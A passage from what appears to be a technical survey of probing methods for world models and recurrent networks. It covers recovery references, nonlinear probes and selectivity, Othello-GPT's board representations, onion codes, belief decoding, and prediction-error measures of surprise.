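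The agent is a GRU with 128 units. When Allchin trained such a network directly on the true states, its accuracy was 1.00 even on sequences four times longer than those in training. The architecture therefore would not explain a probe's failure on an agent that learned from reward.

Such failures were common. With a weak training method, the probe for parity (whether the count of 1s is even or odd) beat the majority class by only one or two percentage points. A stronger method, PPO, raised the margin to between 13 and 20 points, still far below the 46 or so possible with full supervision. Allchin then trained PPO agents on 153 randomly generated automata and counted a failure wherever the average recovered share over five training runs was below one half. Of the 106 failures, 86 were among the 103 permutation automata, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state,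 and 20 were among the 50 others. In a permutation automaton, as in parity, an early symbol affects the state however many symbols follow, whereas in the others a later symbol can erase that effect, so an agent can often rely on the last few symbols.

These probes used episodes played by the agents themselves. A score from such data depends on both how well the network tracks the state and how narrow a range of situations the agent's play produces. For example, if an agent mostly steers a five-state machine back and forth between two states, the probe mostly has to distinguish only those two. Allchin therefore fitted the probes again on uniformly random play, with the networks still frozen. Failures rose from 106 to 112, as ten automata that had passed now failed and four that had failed now passed. For a machine that tracks the remainder of a binary number divided by five, the recovered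 share fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

The problem was how often the agents visited each state. On average they had visited at least 93 per cent of the states, so checking only that every state appeared in their data would not have been enough.

The on-policy score measures what can be decoded while the agent does its task, and the off-policy score is better evidence that the network tracks the state in general. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose a random policy for their evaluation data because it covers the state space broadly. However, random play can produce histories that were rare in training, so a lower off-policy score may partly reflect unfamiliar input. This is less of a concern for Allchin's agents, which had trained on sequences that were half random.

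With these controls in place, the probe can distinguish between agents that look alike when judged by reward alone. One agent, which had to make a sequence end in 1000, earned only 41 per cent of the best achievable reward, yet the probe beat the majority-class baseline by 62 points. This agent acted badly even though its state was decodable. Another agent, which had to satisfy the checksum rule used in product barcodes, also earned far less than it could have, but the probe beat the baseline by only 3 points, so this agent seems never to have learned the state.

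### Memory for objects out of view

Allchin's labels come from a handful of states. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) apply linear probes to a richer kind of memory, that of moving objects that have left the camera's view. They probe FloWM, a world model that predicts video of a simulated room. Six colored blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls while an agent walks and turns among them.

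FloWM's memory is a 33 × 33 map of the floor around the agent, with 256 learned features in each cell. The model holds five copies of the map, one for each velocity that its design allows. At every step it shifts each copy by that copy's velocity and moves all of them to compensate for the agent's motion, so the features that describe a block move with it. The model receives 70 frames with the agent's actions, then 70 more actions without frames. At each step without a frame, a probe must predict each block's exact cell, and random guessing would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The score therefore depends both on what the memory retained and on whether the model moved it correctly.

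McMillen and Yilmaz trained two kinds of probe on the frozen memory. The single-cell probe applies one linear map, with 1,282 parameters, to each cell's features separately, so it can detect a block only if the memory stores something recognisable in that block's own cell. The convolutional probe receives the whole grid and has 7.06 million parameters, more than half as many as FloWM. A block is "in view" if it lies where the camera would be pointing, although the model gets no image.

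| Probe | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell, linear | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Convolutional | 96.5% | 88.6% |

The linear probe's results alone are good evidence of memory, since it places two thirds of the unseen blocks in exactly the right cell out of more than a thousand. But they considerably underestimate the memory, because the linear probe misses about a quarter of the blocks that the convolutional probe places correctly. Placing those blocks requires either features from neighbouring cells or a nonlinear combination of features. The convolutional probe can use both, so this comparison doesn't show which matters. Testing a linear probe with access to the neighbouring cells would help to show which.

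The choice of probe also changes how FloWM compares with other designs. McMillen and Yilmaz built a conventional tracker, which stores each block's position and velocity as plain numbers and receives nearly perfect detections from the simulator. It found 90.8 per cent of the blocks that were out of view. FloWM trails it by about 2 percentage points with one probe and 25 with the other.

With the convolutional probe, FloWM's accuracy is 8 points higher for blocks in view than for blocks out of view, even though the model receives no frames in either case. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this to a step in which the model renders a frame from its memory and writes the rendering back into the cells in view. When a block enters the view, accuracy rises from 89.6 to 94.2 per cent without any new observation. If they are right, this step makes existing information easier to use without adding any.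 A fair test of memory should therefore score only the objects out of view.

### Which part of the state to read

It is fairly clear where to look for a block in a map-like memory, but in a Dreamer-type model a variable may be only in the recurrent state $h$ or only in the stochastic state $z$. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) studies what determines which state holds the variable.

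The main experiments use a DreamerV3-style model and artificial images. A fixed transformation combines a few slowly changing coordinates with a distractor that varies much more to produce a 64 × 64 image. A linear probe on the image recovers the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so the information is available to the model. But the distractor accounts for most of the variation in the pixels, so a model trained to reconstruct the image reduces its error most by encoding the distractor.

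Vakalis gave the model a query head, an extra output trained to predict the coordinates. When the head could read both $h$ and $z$, the model learned to supply the coordinates through $h$, and $z$ still encoded the distractor instead. Someone who probed only $z$ would have concluded that the model had not learned the coordinates. When Vakalis restricted the head to $z$, the $R^2$ for the coordinates in $z$ rose from 0.547 to 0.877 as the weight on the head's loss increased. As a check, Vakalis trained a model whose head received targets shuffled across examples. The $R^2$ for the coordinates was then −0.040, while a probe for the distractor still reached 0.395, which shows that the state and the probe both still worked.

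How many coordinates enter $z$ depends on how many independent things the head has to predict. Let $L$ be the vector of coordinates, with covariance $\Sigma_L$, and let the targets be weighted sums of them, $Y = U^\top L$. Vakalis defines the supervision rank as

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \mathrm{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L U),$$

the number of independent combinations among the targets. A reward that is a single weighted sum of four coordinates has rank one. A model trained on such a reward gave an $R^2$ of only 0.10 for the four coordinates together, although the weighted sum itself scored 0.487. With all four coordinates as targets, the figure was 0.765.

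The two models in that comparison also had different kinds of heads, so Vakalis varied the target rank using only one kind. Targets of rank one to four put as many coordinates into $z$ as their rank. A coordinate counts if its probe score clears a threshold based on models without the targets. Giving a rank-one target more weight did not add a second coordinate. The model's value head produced the same count, with $R^2$ values for the full set of 0.110, 0.272, 0.469 and 0.545.

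This affects which labels researchers should choose. For example, a model that learned from one reward may hold a useful mixture of position and speed, even though separate probes for each score poorly. The rule applies only to information that the other training signals don't put into the state. In an environment where every frame clearly showed all four coordinates, reconstruction alone put all four into the state.

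A variable can also be missing from every part of the state. In another environment, a coefficient fixed within each episode sets how strongly each value of one observation channel depends on the previous value. It can't be recovered from a single frame, but a ridge regression on products of successive frames recovers it with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Vakalis trained five models only to predict the next token and probed the encoder, $h$, $z$, and $h$ and $z$ together at several times in the episode. Neither linear probes nor small neural networks did better than they did with shuffled labels, where they scored within about 0.02 of zero.

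The likely reason is that knowing the coefficient would have lowered the prediction loss by only about 0.3 per cent. Vakalis added a head that had to predict the coefficient and kept the architecture, data and number of training steps the same. In one of two runs, a probe on the state then reached 0.78. In the other, the agent memorised its training episodes, and the probe reached 0.73 only after Vakalis gave the new head ten times the weight.

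In a test by Vakalis, the training loss did not predict how a model would get a variable. The model could get it directly from a frame or from how the simulated system responds over time to known inputs. Vakalis calculated how much the loss would rise without each route's information, and predicted before training that the model would use the route whose removal would raise the loss more. That was the frame route in one setting and the temporal route in another, but the frame route carried the variable in both. The temporal route was also viable, since a model trained without the frame route had a probe score of 0.90.

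So there is little alternative to probing $h$, $z$ and the pair separately in each of several training runs. Vakalis trained 20 models that differed only in their random seeds, near the point where the temporal route starts to work. The variable was decodable in none of them after a quarter of the training steps, and eventually became decodable in 9. Probe results from one trained model may therefore not carry over to the next model from the same recipe.

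### What a failed probe means

Vakalis describes the missing coefficient as "failure under this reader". How much more a researcher can conclude from a low score depends on which other explanations they have ruled out.

A linear probe can fail because the observations never contained the information it is meant to recover. In *SkyNet*, a linear probe on the baseline agent had no positive $R^2$ for the total value of the face-down cards. The agent may have ignored clues in the play, or there may have been hardly any clues. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a recovery reference, which is the score of a strong predictor that receives the raw observations.

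Tan and colleagues provide a recovery reference for their simulated robot finger, which pushes objects of unknown mass, drag and stiffness. The reference is a GRU trained on 16-step windows of the sensor data, and it recovers stiffness with an $R^2$ of 0.78. A linear probe on a world model that received touch as an input, but was not trained to predict it, scored −0.01. Because the GRU could recover stiffness from the sensor data, a lack of information in the data does not explain the probe's failure. For drag, the same model scored 0.14, but the reference on those windows reached only 0.41, so much of the shortfall from a perfect score is not due to the model. A recovery reference is not a strict upper limit, though, because a model that Tan and colleagues trained directly on the hidden parameters had a higher probe score for drag than the reference.

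Another possibility is that the network couldn't have represented the variable. Allchin's supervised networks rule this out, provided they get enough data. For the barcode machine, which has 20 states and 10 symbols, a supervised network fell short with 10,000 training samples and was perfect with 104,000. If Allchin had stopped at 10,000, a failure to learn from reward would have looked like a limit of the architecture.

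A null result may also come from a fault in the probe or the data. As a positive control for each null result on the missing coefficient, Vakalis probed the same state for a quantity known to be in it, and those probes scored between 0.85 and 1.0. *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, a student report by Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa, shows why such controls matter. They trained DreamerV3 on Crafter, a survival game on a large two-dimensional map, and found an $R^2$ of about 0 for the player's position in $h$ and 0.22 in $z$. They concluded that the model fails to store useful representations of space and time. But they obtained the states by passing randomly sampled images through the model. If the images do not arrive in the order of play, $h$ has no history to summarise, and even a model with an excellent memory would score about 0. A probe for something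 that $h$ must contain, such as the previous action, would have shown whether the test could succeed at all.

Finally, the variable may be present in a form that no linear probe can use. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of CartPole through an invertible nonlinear transformation. Nothing was lost, and a nonlinear probe still had an $R^2$ of 1, but the linear probe did poorly. Internò and colleagues derive a bound that separates this cause from a bad model. For networks that predict the next state by adding a change to the current one, the error of the best linear probe for the change in a physical quantity satisfies

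$$\text{probe error} \;\le\; C_1\,\epsilon + C_2\,K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the network's prediction error, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the physical state, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $K$ measures how sharply the quantity curves as a function of that state. Momentum is linear in the velocities, so $K$ is zero and a failed probe suggests that the network predicts badly. For a gravitational force, $K$ is positive, so a linear probe can fail even when the network predicts well.

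The state may still carry information even when a null result survives all these checks. In a recurrent version of Vakalis's two-route experiment, linear probes for the temporal route found nothing, scoring about −0.03 in every setting. Yet the route lowered the model's held-out loss by 0.014 to 0.015 nats per token, so some of the information was reaching the model's predictions.

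## Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can read information that a linear probe misses, such as an angle stored along a curve or a bit stored as the product of two units. The same flexibility lets the probe compute answers that the model never computed. Researchers have several tests for telling these cases apart, but none is enough alone.

### What a hidden layer adds and costs

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here with one hidden layer:

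$$\hat y_t = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 m_t + b_1) + b_2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each hidden unit responds on only one side of a boundary in the state space. A sum of many such units can follow a curve.

Suppose a model stores the positions of a robot and a door but never computes the distance between them. Distance is not a linear function of the positions, so a linear probe predicts it badly. An MLP probe can compute the distance itself from the two positions, so we can't tell from its high score whether the model computes it too. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

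MLP probes are also harder to fit. Ridge regression has an exact solution, while an MLP learns by gradient descent and may not reach the best fit. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of probe on LeWM's embeddings in five tasks. The MLP had the lower average $R^2$ in all five. In the block-pushing task, for example, it scored 0.877 and the linear probe scored 0.923. A network with 256 hidden units can represent almost any linear function of these embeddings, so the MLP's lower scores are due to its training, not to a lack of information in the embeddings.

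Small datasets make this worse. In *ContactGuard*'s experiments with a real robot, one set of probes used the current state and planned actions to predict whether a grasp would fail. On cup grasps, the linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on successes and failures) of 0.760, compared with 0.671 for a small MLP and 0.540 for a large one, which is barely better than chance. All three had AUROCs between 0.866 and 0.875, so the MLPs still ranked the grasps well, but their thresholds were in the wrong place.

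### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang developed it for language models, where a probe might predict each word's part of speech. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, $C(v)$, and keep that label wherever the word $v$ appears. They then train the same kind of probe on these random labels and compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

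In a control task, the same words recur in the test set, so a probe that can memorise each word's label will score well. If the labels of individual examples were shuffled instead, nothing the probe memorised would help on held-out data.

On the language model ELMo, probes that were almost equally accurate differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
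| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also help. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not help consistently.

World models have no vocabulary, so the researcher has to assign the random labels to something other than words, such as the cell where an agent stands in a maze. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position in a sequence. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's chain of thought into another run will succeed, and early states succeed more often than late ones. One control gives each position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the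 real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe reads anything beyond the position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. For an agent, shuffling labels within each time step would test whether the probe reads anything beyond the time step.

For numerical labels, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) defines the probe error reduction,

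$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the task}}{\text{error on the control}},$$

where the control is the average over ten random permutations of the labels. The percentage that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report is $1 - \mathrm{PER}$ times 100. With squared errors, and a control probe that does no better than guessing the average, PER is simply $R^2$. It therefore makes scores easier to compare but doesn't measure memorisation in the way that Hewitt and Liang's control does.

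*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but there are two reasons for caution. First, accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, since random labels are easier to learn if each word's identity is easy to read. This affected *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where the prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task and so looked like the least selective of the probes compared, contrary to the paper's other evidence. Second, selectivity tests whether a probe can memorise labels, not whether it can compute the property itself. A probe with two hidden units can multiply two values from the state if each is either −1 or +1, but it can't memorise a large table, so it would be highly selective even if the model never computed the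 product.

### Untrained networks, raw inputs and the gap

The comparison with an untrained network is also the best check on a probe that computes its own answer. With $S$ for the held-out score, and a new probe fitted to each network, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{untrained}}.$$

If the probe could compute the answer from the input information that an untrained network passes on, it would do only slightly better on the trained network. A large improvement shows that training put the information into a form this probe can use, although the probe may still do the last step of the computation.

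A stricter comparison uses the model's own input instead of an untrained network. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*. OpenVLA is a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters that learned by imitation and never had to predict what happens next. Linear and MLP probes predicted how the embedding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes on the model's internal activations beat probes on the input embeddings in all four sets of tasks. The authors conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

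The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The activations probably contain the model's next action, which is absent from the current scene. A probe could therefore beat the baseline by learning the effects of actions from its own training data, even if the model didn't represent those effects. Giving the baseline both the scene and the chosen action would test for this.

A third quantity compares the two kinds of probe on the same state:

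$$\Delta = R^2_{\text{MLP}} - R^2_{\text{linear}}.$$

A gap near zero means the MLP decoded little that a linear probe could not. A large positive gap means the information is present in a nonlinear form, or the MLP computed the answer itself. A negative gap, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, usually means the MLP needed better training or more data.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which linear and nonlinear probes gave different results involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or telling it that a board existed. It learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. Memorisation can't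 explain this, since a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02 per cent when tested on games that began with any of the four.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
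|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison with the untrained network makes the nonlinear result convincing. If the two-layer probe had been computing the board from the list of moves itself, it should have done well on the untrained network too, but there it hardly beat the linear probe. Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the network's moves changed to fit that board. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

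*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation of the board in the same network by changing the probe's labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues therefore labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6 per cent accurate. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe was 75.0 per cent accurate and a nonlinear probe was 98.7 per cent accurate.

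The arithmetic is that of the hidden bit stored as a product. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, and let $r$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Then

$$c = r\,p.$$

If a network stores $r$ and $p$ linearly, a linear probe can recover almost nothing about $c$, because the direction that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next. The linear probe's score fits this account. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The nonlinear probe probably read $r$ and $p$ and multiplied them.

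Li and colleagues' linear result was therefore correct for the labels they used, but the network had learned different ones. Their nonlinear result also stands, since the network does track the board, though the explanation of how it does so has changed. Editing the network's representation of the board also became easier, because Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a vector to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted legal moves, against 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit.

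Later work supports the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained nearly the same accuracies with the new labels and found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar board features. None of these networks chooses moves to win, so this is evidence about tracking a hidden state, not about planning with it.

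### A code that ordinary probes miss

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a counterexample to the idea, suggested by the Othello results, that every nonlinear result hides a linear code. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. Large networks stored each position in its own set of dimensions. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 units, used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and marked its position by the length of the vector.

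A simplified version of this code is

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,j-1} e(i_j), \qquad \gamma = 0.4,$$

where $e(i_j)$ is the vector for the symbol at position $j$. The first symbol has a weight of 1, and all the later weights together add up to less than 0.67, so the first symbol dominates. The network outputs that symbol, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it from the memory. The second symbol then dominates, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

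Several probes were trained to recover the whole sequence from the final state. The middle column is for networks of the same small size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs while repeating the sequence.

| Probe | 64 units | 64 units, no feedback | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Built for the onion code | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
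| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network can repeat the sequence with 97 per cent accuracy, but the ordinary MLP probe fails almost as completely as the linear probe. Using only these two probes would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network had not retained the sequence. The probe with the same design as the network's own decoder succeeds, as Pimentel and colleagues' argument for matching the probe to the component would suggest.

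The middle column shows that size alone doesn't produce the onion code. Without feedback, the network can't peel off layers, and it learns a code that a linear probe reads fairly well. So how a network reads its memory influences how it writes to it. This is relevant to world models because Dreamer's memory is also a GRU and receives its own samples as input during imagination. But Csordás and colleagues didn't test world models, and they point out that the onion code suits a list that the network reads in order, not a memory it must consult in any order.

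*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the counterexample among the evidence against the strong claim that networks represent everything linearly. It also notes that finding a linear code for one feature does not show that another feature has one.

### Is a simpler probe stronger evidence?

The argument for simple probes is that they have little capacity to compute the answer themselves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) offers some support from a related method, which maps a network's activations onto the variables of a proposed algorithm and then tests the mapping by swapping values. Nonlinear maps fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while the fit of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely. If a map fits well whether or not the network can do the task, its fit is weak evidence about the network. The paper prefers the linear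 map but acknowledges that it can't justify this preference formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the network, so it may have learned part of the task too.

Hewitt and Liang note that other researchers defend MLP probes because useful properties may be encoded nonlinearly, and because MLPs tend to show the same trends as simpler probes. Pimentel and colleagues' information-theoretic argument also supports using the best-performing probe. Simple probes can fail badly, as they do on the onion code.

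Treating positive and negative results separately resolves much of the disagreement. A positive result is stronger when it comes from a linear probe, because the model, rather than the probe, has done most of the computation. If a flexible probe fails after adequate training, that is stronger negative evidence than a linear probe's failure, though still not proof. Othello-GPT illustrates why it helps to run both. With linear probes alone, researchers would probably have taken the small improvement over an untrained network as a sign that the network did not represent the board. The nonlinear probe gave them a reason to look for better labels.

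### Two world models on Atari games

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied a linear probe (ridge regression) and a nonlinear probe (an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units) to two world models that simulate the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image, using a network that compresses the image to a bottleneck and expands it again. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the console's memory.

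These are the best scores across layers for the ball in *Breakout*:

| Model and quantity | Linear $R^2$ | MLP $R^2$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| IRIS, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| DIAMOND, horizontal position | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| DIAMOND, vertical position | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Zhang puts the gap at no more than 0.06 and calls the representations approximately linear. That limit holds for IRIS in both games and for DIAMOND in *Pong*, where no gap exceeds 0.03, but not for DIAMOND in *Breakout*. The gap can be much larger in a single layer. In one of DIAMOND's decoder layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and the MLP scored 0.91.

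Part of that difference probably comes from how the linear probe was fitted. A score well below 0 is worse than predicting the average, which suggests overfitting. A larger ridge penalty would have reduced it, but Zhang used the same penalty everywhere. The baseline on raw pixels has the same problem, with a score of −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position. It is too weak to show how much the models added, particularly for the MLP, whose natural baseline is an equally flexible probe on the pixels. For the paddle's position and the score, raw pixels already gave an $R^2$ above 0.998, so both models' nearly perfect results are little evidence of what they learned.

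In IRIS, a linear probe on the image tokenizer's output already reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. The probe was therefore mostly reading a good encoding of the current image rather than the result of modelling the game's dynamics. Zhang acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss what the transformer contributes over time.

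Zhang also moved IRIS's hidden states along the linear probes' directions, $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$. The predicted tokens changed more as the step $\alpha$ grew, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses these representations. But a large enough step in almost any direction would change the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also doesn't show whether the ball moved to where the edit specified.

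### Decoding a belief instead of a single answer

All the probes above give one answer for each state. An agent that can't see everything should also represent how uncertain it is, and a probe can test for this by outputting a probability for every possible hidden state. Let $q(s \mid m_t)$ be the probability that the probe gives to hidden state $s$. Training minimises $-\ln q(s_t \mid m_t)$, where $s_t$ is the true state. If the agent's memory $m_t$ depends only on its history, the average loss splits into two parts:

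$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\ln q(s_t \mid m_t)\bigr] = H(s_t \mid \text{history}) + \mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(b_t \,\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid m_t)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first part is uncertainty that no agent could remove. The second is the distance between the probe's output and the correct belief $b_t$, which is zero only if the probe recovers that belief exactly. The output has to be uncertain when the history leaves room for doubt and confident when it doesn't. A spread-out output alone doesn't show this, because an agent that had forgotten where it was would produce one too.

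Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) did early experiments of this kind in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to predict future observations, then used an MLP to decode a distribution over the agent's position and orientation. In a small grid world, an agent that saw only the 5 × 5 square around it wandered at random through a room. The decoded distribution was broad at first and shrank only as the agent's movements ruled out positions. When the agent saw a wall at step 32, the distribution immediately narrowed to three neighbouring possibilities, and about 20 steps later to one. In a 3D test, the agent started in one of two identical hallways. The decoder gave weight to both until the agent could look out of the exit, then identified the correct one.

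One of their results shows how a decoder can supply an answer without reading it from the agent's memory. In a room where the objects were in the same positions in every episode, the decoder located them almost equally well whichever training method had produced the memory, with losses between 0.040 and 0.049. When each episode placed the objects at random, the losses rose to between 0.48 and 0.50. Guo and colleagues concluded that the decoder had probably memorised the fixed positions. In another environment, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, so the objects were important for predicting what it would see. For the method that predicted up to 30 steps ahead given the agent's actions, the loss for object positions was 0.086 with these objects, compared with 0.164 with objects that did nothing.

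Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) also decoded a map in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*. Their agent moved through a simulated city of colored blocks, and a convolutional network drew the city from above using only the agent's memory. New buildings appeared on the map as the agent saw them and stayed there after it turned away. Training the model to predict further ahead improved the maps, up to a point. A contrastive method, which learns to pick the true future observation out of a set of decoys, gave the best estimates of the agent's position but poor maps. A model that generated future images gave the best maps.

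Gregor and colleagues also compared types of memory. A memory that stored every past vector in a separate slot gave worse maps than one that compressed the past. They thought that the information was probably all there but hard for their decoder to extract, so the result may reflect how accessible the memory was more than what it contained.

More recent studies often avoid the problem by choosing environments where the correct belief can be calculated, then training a linear probe to predict it directly, as Hennig and colleagues did for agents that learn from reward. Most of this work is on language models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a transformer trained on the output of two hidden processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about both, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026)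 tests existing language models on 40 hidden processes. It compares the probes with controls, including one for whether the model tracks only its next-token predictions. For one of the processes, the beliefs are a linear function of those predictions, so linear probes cannot show which of the two the model tracks.

Predicting the belief is a stricter test than naming the most likely state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight possible values in ordinary-looking text and compares a model trained on that text with control models. For one control model, the probe predicted the current value more often than chance, but its $R^2$ for the correct belief was low.

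## Prediction error as a measure of surprise

Prediction error is easy to record but harder to interpret than a probe's score. A large error can come from a false belief, but also from noise, an unfamiliar image or ordinary motion.

### Four measurements called surprise

Researchers use "surprise" for many quantities, including reconstruction error, latent distance, the KL divergence between posterior and prior, and negative log-likelihood. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) sorts 18 formal definitions of surprise into four categories.

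Squared error and probabilistic measures of surprise often agree. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) points out that squared error is, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian with fixed variance. When that study replaced squared error with KL divergence, its results on physics videos changed only slightly.

The KL divergence can also be high when the reconstruction error is low. Suppose a Dreamer-type model's prior gives a probability of 0.05 to a familiar door being open, and the door opens. The posterior now gives that state a probability of 1, so the KL divergence is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ nats. But the reconstruction error is low, because the model has learned to draw open doors and the posterior is computed from the image itself.

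Now suppose the door stays shut and the camera adds faint static. A 64 × 64 color image has 12,288 values. If they range from 0 to 1 and the static has a standard deviation of 0.1, the static adds about 123 to the squared error, or 61 nats to the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian with a variance of 1. If the encoder ignores the static, the posterior still matches the prior and the KL divergence stays near zero.

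| Event | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Negative log-likelihood of the image | Latent distance in a JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar door opens unexpectedly | Low | 3.00 nats | About 3 nats above normal | Depends on how far apart the embeddings of an open and a shut door are |
| Static that the encoder ignores | High | Near 0 | About 61 nats above normal | Near 0 |

Latent distance does not depend on probability. If the embeddings of an open and a shut door are 0.1 apart, predicting the wrong one gives a squared error of 0.01, however unlikely the actual outcome was. Halving every embedding would also quarter the error without changing the information they contain, so latent errors can't be compared between models.

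Reconstruction error works best for detecting unfamiliar images. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) uses DreamerV3's reconstruction error as a rough distance from the training data, and assumes that the policy, which learned from the same data, will also be unreliable wherever this error is high. This approach would miss the door, which looks familiar even though the model did not predict that it would open.

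### Noise without a false belief

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next observation given the history, and $\hat p$ the model's prediction. The average negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb E[-\ln \hat p(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat p).$$

The first term is the entropy of the environment, which no model can reduce, and the second measures how wrong the model is.

A correct model can have a higher prediction error than a wrong one. A perfect model of a fair die has a surprise of $\ln 6 = 1.79$ nats on every roll. A model that wrongly gives a fair coin a 0.9 chance of landing heads has an average surprise of 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 come from its false belief.

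Measuring how much an observation changes a belief can avoid this problem, depending on which belief is measured. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) distinguishes Shannon surprise, the negative log-probability of an observation, from Bayesian surprise, which is how much the observation changes beliefs about how the world works. For someone who already knows that a die is fair, each roll has a Shannon surprise of 1.79 nats and a Bayesian surprise of zero.

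Dreamer's KL divergence is often called "Bayesian surprise" too, but it compares beliefs about the current state, not about the rules of the environment. If the stochastic state records the result of each die roll, the posterior will differ from even a perfect prior by 1.79 nats. Noise therefore raises the divergence only if the encoder records it.

### Violation of expectation

One way to deal with unavoidable error is to compare two scenes that are equally hard to predict. Developmental psychologists use a similar comparison with infants, who can't describe what they expect. An infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, the psychologist infers that the event violated an expectation.

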